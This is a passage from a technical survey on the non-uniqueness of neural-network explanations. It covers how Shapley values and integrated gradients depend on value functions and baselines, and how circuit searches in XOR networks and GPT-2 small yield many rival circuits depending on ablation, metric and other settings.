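The first term is the change the scores predict, and the bracket is the change that occurs. For a given distribution of perturbations, a formula gives the scores that minimise this error, and these scores are unique if the perturbations vary independently enough to distinguish the features. A different distribution usually has different optimal scores. The test can therefore rank methods only after someone has chosen the perturbations, which is one of the choices that made the methods disagree.

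### The many Shapley values

Shapley values are provably the only scores with certain properties, but computing them still requires choosing values for absent features. They are defined from a value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. A trained model doesn't define this function, because it needs a number for every input.

The two main ways of handling absent features give different results when features are correlated. An interventional value function fills in the absent features with draws from a reference distribution, regardless of the present features' values. A conditional value function averages only over cases in which the present features have their actual values. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often, and that the model ignores x₂, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input to explain is (1, 1).

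| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two averages differ only in the third row. If x₂ is known to be 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional average ignores this link and stays at ½. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders gives interventional Shapley values of ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional values are ¼ each, so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

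Both answers are useful. On COMPAS data, conditional values would mislead someone who wants to know whether a model uses a defendant's race, since they can give race a high score merely because it is correlated with other features. They may be useful to someone who wants to know what race reveals about the prediction. Interventional values avoid this problem, but they depend on running the model on impossible inputs, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a real model may not have been trained to give sensible outputs there.

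TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, supports both kinds of value function, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different scores whenever features are correlated. Two analysts using it can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction without either having made an error. Sundararajan and Najmi called these versions "the many Shapley values" and argued that the uniqueness theorem cannot be used to choose between them, since each is the Shapley value of a different value function.

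Changing the baseline causes disagreements just as large. In one experiment that Sarpong and Commey describe, replacing a zero baseline with the mean input reversed the sign of most features' integrated-gradients scores, even though the model and input stayed the same.

### What the axioms settle

The uniqueness theorem is still worth following step by step, because the proof shows what it takes for granted. It fixes v and sets the value of the empty set to zero. It then requires four things of the scores:

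- They add up to the value of the full set.
- Two features that are interchangeable in v get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof builds v from simple pieces, one for each non-empty set T of features. Each piece is 1 when every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the piece, so they score zero. Features inside T are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each scores 1 divided by the number of features in T. Any v is a weighted sum of these pieces, so the fourth requirement determines all its scores.

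On inputs of 0 and 1, the function min(a + b, 1) equals a + b − ab. With a baseline of (0, 0), this is the piece for {a}, plus the piece for {b}, minus the piece for {a, b}. Feature a gets 1 from the first piece, 0 from the second and −½ from the third, for a total of ½, as before. Every step is determined once v is chosen, but the proof would work equally well with a different v.

In the example with the unused feature, the third requirement does not rule out the conditional values, because it applies to v and not to the model. The feature x₂ has no effect on f, but it changes the conditional v from ½ to 1 when it arrives first.

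Integrated gradients also has uniqueness theorems, which Sarpong and Commey collect. The theorems require completeness, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Together with some conditions on sensitivity, linearity and symmetry, these requirements single out the straight path from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof assumes in advance a path and a class of methods to consider.

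Economists know the formula for integrated gradients as the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs. Ordinary Shapley values add features one by one, while the Aumann–Shapley value introduces them all together, gradually and at the same rate. Even with a fixed baseline, someone must still choose between the two methods.

### What agreement would not settle

Even if all the methods used the same value function and baseline and gave the same scores, it would still be unclear what a reader could conclude from them. Take a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness alone forces the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). The functions f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 for both. But their slopes at t = 1 are 1 and −1, so a small increase in t from 1 raises f and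 lowers g. A user therefore cannot infer from the score which way the output will move.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, and to sufficiently rich model classes, a condition neural networks easily meet. For some questions about how such a model behaves near an input, the scores from these methods can do no better than random guessing. Sarpong and Commey cite the result as a reason methods are bound to disagree. The one-feature example suggests a different lesson, since the methods agree there and the score still doesn't help.

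*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion. An explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing definite about a complex decision function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. In the example, if we had known that the function was a straight line, a score of 1 would have fixed its slope.

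A user can still answer a specific question about a model. To find out whether a defendant's risk score would fall if the defendant were five years older, the user can change the age and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct, repeated evaluation once the user has a definite task, and report that it can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

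## How many circuits can pass the same test in one network?

Most of the conflicts between saliency maps arose because the methods measured different quantities. Circuits might avoid this problem, since researchers can apply the same test to every candidate, with the same replacement value, inputs and metric. If only one circuit passed, the test would have identified it. Checking every candidate is feasible only in very small networks, so the most complete counts of passing circuits come from those.

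### Checking every candidate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with a few layers of neurons to compute XOR. XOR takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Researchers can explain such a network by finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, or by starting from a candidate algorithm and then looking for the parts of the network that carry it out. Both approaches have two steps, and Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively at each of the four steps.

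| Search | Condition for passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour without error | 85 |
| Interpretations of a circuit | A logic gate for each neuron fits the neurons' activations | about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | Network and algorithm respond alike when internal states are swapped | more than one |
| Places in the network for an algorithm | The same swap test, with a perfect score and no superfluous parts | 159 |

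Combining the circuits with their interpretations gives roughly 45,000 explanations of a function with four possible inputs.

Testing a subgraph on the four possible XOR inputs is not very selective, because there are only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. A network with two input neurons, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output neuron has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Keeping or removing each connection gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subgraphs, so at least 16,384 of them must share the same pattern of answers. That pattern may not be the correct one for XOR, because many subgraphs have no path from input to output and always give the same answer. But with so many subgraphs and so few patterns, it would be surprising if exactly one subgraph computed XOR.

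A made-up circuit shows how one set of activations can fit several interpretations. Suppose neuron p is high only when a = 1 and b = 0, neuron q is high only when a = 0 and b = 1, and the output is high when either p or q is. The output neuron could be an OR gate or an XOR gate, because p and q are never high together. If a researcher instead reads low activations of p and q as 1 and high ones as 0, the output neuron could be a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

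The swap test can rule out some of these interpretations. We can run the network on (1, 0), where p is high and q is low, but copy in q's activation from a run on (0, 1), where q is high. Both neurons are then high, which no ordinary input could cause. The network should now output 1 if the output neuron is an OR gate and 0 if it is an XOR gate. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the candidate algorithm give the same output. This test is stricter than checking a circuit's answers because the internal values must also behave as the algorithm requires. Even so, more than one algorithm passed, and Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network with perfect IIA.

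### Larger networks and harder tasks

The number of tied explanations grew with network size. Between the smallest and largest networks in the study, one median count of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. Training a single network on several Boolean functions lowered the counts but did not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

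A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the architecture and training of small networks to see when equivalent circuits arise. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor, with simpler tasks leading to more redundant circuits. This fits the finding about training on several functions, since both complex tasks and additional functions leave a network with less spare capacity.

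The follow-up also reports that the networks trained on simpler tasks had collapsed to one causal pathway, even as the number of circuits grew. The number of circuits therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms a network has, and Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can express the same mechanism.

### Pushing two searches apart in GPT-2

A language model has too many subgraphs to check them all, so in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that were as different as possible from ones they already had. They (a different team from the Chen and colleagues who analysed logic gates) worked mainly with GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues had found the IOI circuit. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

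Their search, a method called DiscoGP, gives each edge e an adjustable number lₑ. The sigmoid function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that controls how likely the search is to keep the edge. The model's own weights stay fixed while the search adjusts these numbers to reduce a total loss:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The λ values set how much each term matters. The fidelity term penalises a circuit that performs the task badly when everything else is off, and the sparsity term penalises it for keeping many edges. The completeness term penalises it if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The last term is the new one:

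L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e of the circuits already found,

where |E| is the total number of edges. Reusing an edge now costs more than using a fresh one, so the search reuses an edge only when it is hard to replace.

On IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Run alone, each ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the prompts. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammar, the two circuits for each task had accuracies between 91.3% and 100% and overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

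By design, the penalty makes circuits differ more than they do across ordinary reruns. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%, and pairs for the other tasks by 20% to 26%. A researcher who ran the search twice would typically see overlaps like these. The lower overlaps found with the penalty are better evidence of non-identifiability, which depends on whether very different circuits can pass the test, even if they are hard to find.

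Measured overlap also depends on whether the researcher counts edges or nodes. The two IOI circuits shared 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. Each circuit included around 70% of all the nodes, so a large node overlap was likely anyway. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the same components.

### What the rival circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on IOI with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 99.59% accuracy and about 929 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They concluded that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

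The circuits may have a common core even if the edges they all share are a small fraction of the edges found in at least one. Adding more runs can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second, so the fraction will fall either way. A better approach is to compare the overlap with that of edges picked at random.

| IOI circuits | Found with the penalty | Expected from random sets of the same size |
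|---|---|---|
| Edges shared by the two circuits | 96 | about 46 |
| Overlap of the two circuits | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 11 | practically 0 |
| Edges in at least one of 20 circuits | 7,382 | about 14,300 |

The searches reused edges far more than chance would predict, even though the penalty discouraged reuse. The shared set had 11 edges after the sixteenth run, and the last four runs removed none of them. When Chen and colleagues ran only these 11 edges, the network still got more than 90% of the prompts right.

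If 11 edges account for most of each circuit's performance, many of the other 900 or so may contribute little. The sparsity penalty discourages such edges but doesn't forbid them, and an appendix to the paper acknowledges that they may be partly noise. The 4.1% figure counts every edge equally, so it understates how much the circuits rely on the same parts.

The completeness scores support the same conclusion. When the researchers switched off the 1,158 edges of one IOI circuit and left the rest of the network on, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges were still on. If that other circuit were an independent alternative, the network should still have been able to use it. Either it depends on some of the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

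### A circuit of three edges

An exhaustive search within the 11 shared edges found a circuit of only three edges. They form a single path from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to attention head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. On its own, this circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of the prompts.

This circuit cannot work in the way that Wang and colleagues described. In an attention head, queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads, and values determine what it copies from them. The path supplies only the values, and everything else is set to zero, so the head cannot give one token more weight than another and averages over all the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it reads. The circuit may therefore pass the test by counting names. In an IOI prompt the wrong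 name appears twice and the right one once, so a head that lowered a name's score each time it appeared would tend to leave the right name ahead.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the three edges were indispensable by removing them from the otherwise intact network. They had kept only prompts that the network answers correctly, so its accuracy before the removal was 100%.

| Edges removed from the full network | IOI accuracy |
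|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The network still performs the task after losing any one edge, but not after losing two. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the damaged network usually selects the wrong name. The single-edge result applies to the full network, where other routes remain. In the three-edge circuit, removing any edge would cut the only path from input to output.

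The three edges were hard to replace as a set. Removing them from the IOI circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that could not use any of them found no circuit that scored above 80%.

The paper still argues that the three edges are dispensable, because the searches succeeded without them once the researchers split the prompts into two groups. In one group the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. For example, "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" belongs to the first group, because the answer is Jason. But this split makes the task much easier, since a circuit for each group could copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated. Success on the separate groups therefore doesn't show that the network can do the original task without the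 three edges.

Many circuits with very different edges pass the test on IOI, but they are not arbitrary, because nearly all of them depend on a small set of shared edges. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, where 20 IOI circuits averaged 80% accuracy and shared 39 edges.

### Why different edges can add up to the same output

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, whichever other edges are present. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions, so different circuits can have the same effect. If six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} all add up to 7, and no two of them share an edge. Some pairs must have the same sum because there are 15 pairs but only nine possible sums, from 3 to 11.

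The proof applies the same idea to a network:

1. Describe each edge by a list of D numbers, which are its contributions to every relevant logit on every test prompt. The list for a circuit is the sum of the lists for its edges.
2. Divide the possible lists into bins of width δ. If no single contribution is larger than B, the circuits with s edges fall into at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D bins. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must share a bin, and none of their summed contributions differ by more than δ.
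3. Count how many circuits could overlap heavily with any given one. If a bin contains more circuits than that, at least two of them have a low overlap.
4. Suppose the full network's top logit always leads the next by at least γ. If a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same, because the leader cannot fall far enough, nor its rival rise far enough, to close the gap.

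The proof needs strong assumptions. It leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream, and it treats the effects of edges as very nearly additive. Assuming additivity may be reasonable for a small change to a network, but these circuits switch off around 97% of the edges. Attribution patching makes a similar approximation for only one edge at a time, and its estimates can still be far off.

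Sharing a bin also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be wrong. The proof that they are faithful relies on the assumption that their logits are already close to the full network's, which is much of what one would want to prove.

Even with these assumptions, the proof guarantees rival circuits only for small tests. With one edge for each attention head and MLP block, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The bound in step 2 allows at least two bins for each of the D numbers, so there are at least 2ᴰ bins. Once D reaches 156, as it does with 156 prompts and one logit each, the circuits no longer outnumber the bins. The finer graph used in the experiments has far more circuits, but each extra prompt or logit at least doubles the number of bins.

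Rival circuits may still be common beyond that limit. IOI prompts are very similar, so an edge probably has much the same effect on all of them, and circuits would fall into a small fraction of the bins. The argument makes rivals unsurprising, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

### How demanding was the test?

The same reasoning suggests that fewer circuits should pass a test with more outputs to match. On the IOI test, a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one to count as correct on a prompt. It could assign almost all its probability to "the", as long as "Mary" stayed slightly ahead of "John". The full model's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, but a circuit with odds of 1.01 to 1 would score just as well.

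The test was strict in another respect. Chen and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit could not use information from the rest of the network. They call circuits that work alone in this way "sheaves". Using activations from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros would still have given the circuit any information that the original and corrupted prompts share. But zero ablation also puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and the intact network may not rely on a circuit that works in those states.

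It would be wrong to blame zero ablation for the whole problem, because rivals also appeared without it. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, the automated search that removes edges one by one, and changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. Those heads work in parallel, so there is no natural order among them. As in the small example with components A and B, the order affected what remained:

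| What replaces a removed edge | Edges found in every run | Edges found in at least one run | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

With corrupted activations, 29% of the edges that appeared in any run appeared in every run, compared with 4% under zero ablation at the same threshold for removing an edge. Attribution patching has no such order to vary, but its circuits changed when the researchers changed the names in the prompts, even though the names are irrelevant to the task.

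In the most informative comparison, Chen and colleagues varied what a circuit had to reproduce. They used Edge Pruning, another search that learns which edges to keep, which replaces removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts. They ran it repeatedly with two different losses. The task loss rewards the circuit for the right answer. The KL loss requires it to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2.

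| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | KL | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges under the KL loss, up from 6.4%. The circuits were also larger, and larger circuits overlap more by chance, but random sets of 499 edges would overlap by less than 1%. The simplest explanation is that many circuits pass the looser test but would fail a stricter one.

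Chen and colleagues instead think the apparent stability is misleading, because the KL loss makes the search keep edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with choosing a name. The lower task accuracies under the KL loss give this view some support. Both explanations may be partly right. A circuit that has to predict how likely "the" is as well as which name comes next must contain parts for both jobs, and the parts that such circuits share may serve either one. The comparison doesn't show which of the shared edges help to choose the name, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations.

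The 0.340 figure comes from ordinary reruns, so it is not a limit on how much two circuits can differ under the KL loss. The researchers could not add the overlap penalty because of how Edge Pruning controls sparsity. In DiscoGP, that penalty reduced the overlap of two IOI circuits from 18.5% to 4.1%. A search designed to find different circuits under the KL loss might find pairs that share much less than a third of their edges.

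## How far does the circuit depend on the chosen intervention and metric?

Several circuits can pass the same test, and researchers also choose the test. If a circuit passes with one replacement value, metric or set of prompts but fails with another, causal interventions may only have moved the arbitrary choice from a saliency map's baseline to an experiment's settings. Some disagreement between circuits is expected, because changing a setting such as the replacement value can change the question being tested. But this doesn't explain disagreement that comes from settings such as the number of prompts sampled.

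### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic study of these settings. It compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Gaussian noising keeps the words but adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent them.

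An earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in MLP blocks in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak, around layer 16, when they used noise. When they replaced tokens instead, the peak was hard to see and only between a fifth and a half as high.

They also patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, they detected one of the three name movers using token replacement and none using noise. Using noise, they detected one of the two heads that register a repeated name, but token replacement missed both. The results also depended on which words they corrupted. They missed most of the name movers when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with almost every technique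 when they instead changed the first mention of each name. Every head they detected was already in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so the settings only changed which part of that circuit they found.

Some settings are worse than others. In the token-replacement runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03. A head that hurts performance can at most lower this to zero, so its effect cannot be below −0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, and probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers. Logit difference has no such floor and detected both.

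Noise has a different fault in that it seems to put the network in an abnormal state. Name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda have good reasons for recommending token replacement and logit difference.

A year later, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed how they tested its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at the token positions the circuit doesn't use.

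| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace activations with values from other prompts, not their mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more reference prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

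A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full network does. The last row concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. Both procedures are ways to answer the same question about the network, but dividing the averages hides that the circuit overshoots on the first prompt and falls short on the second.

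Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier patching and circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

### Which question does each ablation answer?

The strongest evidence that an ablation helps define the task comes from a network whose workings are fully known. Miller and colleagues studied a network built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its attention heads needs each token's position, which it receives through an edge from the input.

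Two interventions can give opposite but correct results for an edge that carries a position signal. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the edge's activation with its value from another text changes neither the signal nor the output, and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the signal, so the edge looks essential.

An earlier evaluation of automated search did not account for this difference. It counted the edge as part of the true circuit, which is right for zero ablation, but the search methods it tested used or approximated resampling, so they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three methods to work on edges, compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires, and found that each recovered it perfectly.

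For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation suits someone who takes that decision for granted and wants to know how the network picks the name. The same reasoning extends to the other common ablations:

| Replacement value | What the replacement keeps | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
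| Zero | Nothing | Does the network need this component's output at all? |
| Mean over reference prompts | Whatever is constant across those prompts | Does the network need the part that varies among them? |
| Value from another prompt for the same task | Whatever the two prompts share | Does the network need what is specific to this prompt? |
| Value from a prompt that differs in one respect | Everything but that difference | Does the component carry that piece of information? |
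| Best constant (optimal ablation) | Whatever one well-chosen constant can supply | Does the network need this component to respond to the input? |

The first and third questions can have opposite answers for the same neurons. In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal had a large effect on the margin (the logit difference between the two answers).

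Setting all 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The group's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and the pattern held for rephrased questions. A group chosen using these questions and then kept fixed also lowered the margin on ten new questions by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

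Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most. The neurons' activations are nearly constant across the questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. If a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, a swap should have about a twentieth of the effect of zeroing, or a little over 1% of the margin. The network depends on the constant signal that these neurons supply, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about a particular country. A control with random neurons cannot distinguish a constant signal from country-specific information, because random neurons supply neither.

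A faithfulness score means little unless we know which ablation produced it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small under three ablations. A score of 1 means the circuit's average margin equals the full network's, and 0 means it equals an empty circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean | Values from other prompts | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
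| Manual circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit's score is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest to 1 under resampling, so the choice of ablation changes the ranking of the circuits as well as their scores. In the study, the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits were chosen partly for good scores under resampling, which gives them an advantage in that column.

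The metric matters as much as the intervention in these experiments. GPT-2 small seldom picks the wrong name, so its average margin is a poor measure of its mistakes. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit scored 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. Under resampling, it reproduced 40.6% of them, even though its score was much lower. A researcher studying how the network succeeds would prefer mean ablation to resampling, but one diagnosing its errors might not.

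Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of intervention. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the input to ESM-3, a language model for proteins, and evaluates the circuits found with each way under the others. The choice affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected the underlying mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reports that its conclusions hold. Those conclusions concern how circuits for different tasks compare, and they may depend less on the type of ablation than a list of edges does.

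### A grid of 15,840 settings

Most of the studies above change a few settings at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven kinds of choice together. It is also a single-author preprint and covers only GPT-2 small on IOI. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and committed to the analysis plan, including the thresholds for calling a result positive or negative, before the main run.

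Mahale asked how often two competent analysts using different settings would file different claims if companies used circuits as evidence for regulators. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation that describes the general logic of a high-risk system, so a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim. The claim named the layers that hold most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

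The flip rate F answers this. With N circuits in total, of which n_c give claim c,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the claims. The fraction is the chance that two circuits drawn at random give the same claim, so F is the chance that they differ. For example, if ten circuits split 6, 3 and 1 among three claims, F is 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6. With nine claims, F cannot be much above 1 − 1/9, or 89%, however evenly the circuits divide.

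The overall flip rate was 73.2%. The table lists the options for each choice and the flip rate when analysts agree only on that choice.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for finding edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
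| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Five of the seven ablations use corrupted prompts and two don't, which makes 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying these by the other options gives 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. A planned seventh objective crashed on every attempt because of a fault in the software library.

Agreeing on any one choice doesn't solve the problem, but agreeing on two might help much more. Together, the ablation and the type of corrupted prompt account for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size strongly influences the claims. Fixing either choice alone lowers the flip rate by only two or three points, but the effect of fixing both can't be inferred from the single-choice results.

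#### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, out of the 32,491 in the graph. This complicates the two most striking results.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, which is close to what the circuits' sizes alone would impose. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 10/1,000, or 1%. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

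The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the circuits, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. Mahale says these claims contradict each other. That would be true if they described circuits of the same size, but a single ranking of edges could produce both if its top ten edges were in late layers and most of its top 10,000 were in early ones.

The more informative comparison is between circuits of equal size, with size left out of the claim. Averaged across sizes, analysts still disagree about which layers matter in 27% of pairs. The flip rate was zero at 5,000 and 10,000 edges, where every circuit gave the same claim, and between 34% and 58% at each smaller size. The largest circuits may agree only because they include so much of the network.

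Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. When all sizes are pooled, the random circuits gave more consistent claims than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. The table shows why this pooled comparison is misleading.

| Edges | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
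| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so all such circuits support the same claim. At fixed size, the average flip rate was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. More than half of the pairs in that comparison are pairs of ten-edge circuits, and at that size the discovered circuits are clearly more consistent. The search does find something about the network, but its results vary a good deal with the settings.

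#### Specifications that gave no circuit

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. In the other 52.3%, no circuit met the required score. Mahale discarded 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which usually means the loss of performance when the explanation's parts are removed, and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which scores the circuit on its own. Comprehensiveness was the metric in a quarter of all specifications but in 52% of those that produced a claim. The flip rate therefore gives more weight to comprehensiveness, and it could have been higher or lower if the metrics had been equally represented.

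#### A rule for using circuits as evidence

Mahale proposes that a claim should count as "filable" only if enough of the defensible specifications agree on it. With a tolerance of α, the most common claim must have a share of at least 1 − α. The leading claim in the study had a share of 41.1%, short of the 80% required at the loosest tolerance, 20%.

An auditor can apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct, but someone still has to decide which are defensible, and a company could pass more easily by listing only a few similar ones. Agreement also doesn't make a claim informative. A collection of random 1,000-edge circuits would satisfy the rule, because the claim would be the same for all of them. The rule makes more sense as a minimum requirement than as proof of a good explanation.

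Some of the measured disagreement is legitimate. Zero ablation and resampling measure different things, so analysts who use them should sometimes get different circuits. Mahale counts this as a flip, which is fair for a regulator who receives a claim without the settings, but the difference is less clearly a fault in the circuits. Sarpong and Commey made the same point about saliency maps that use different baselines. Differences in what the methods measure can't explain all of the disagreement, though, and Mahale found that the circuits agreed on individual prompts hardly more often than chance.

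### When is a group of neurons sufficient?

The choice of cut-off can make an explanation look unique or replaceable even when the neurons stay the same. The second part of Yavuz's preprint shows this with two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the character is Simba and then answer "Scar". The idea came from an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which reported that removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

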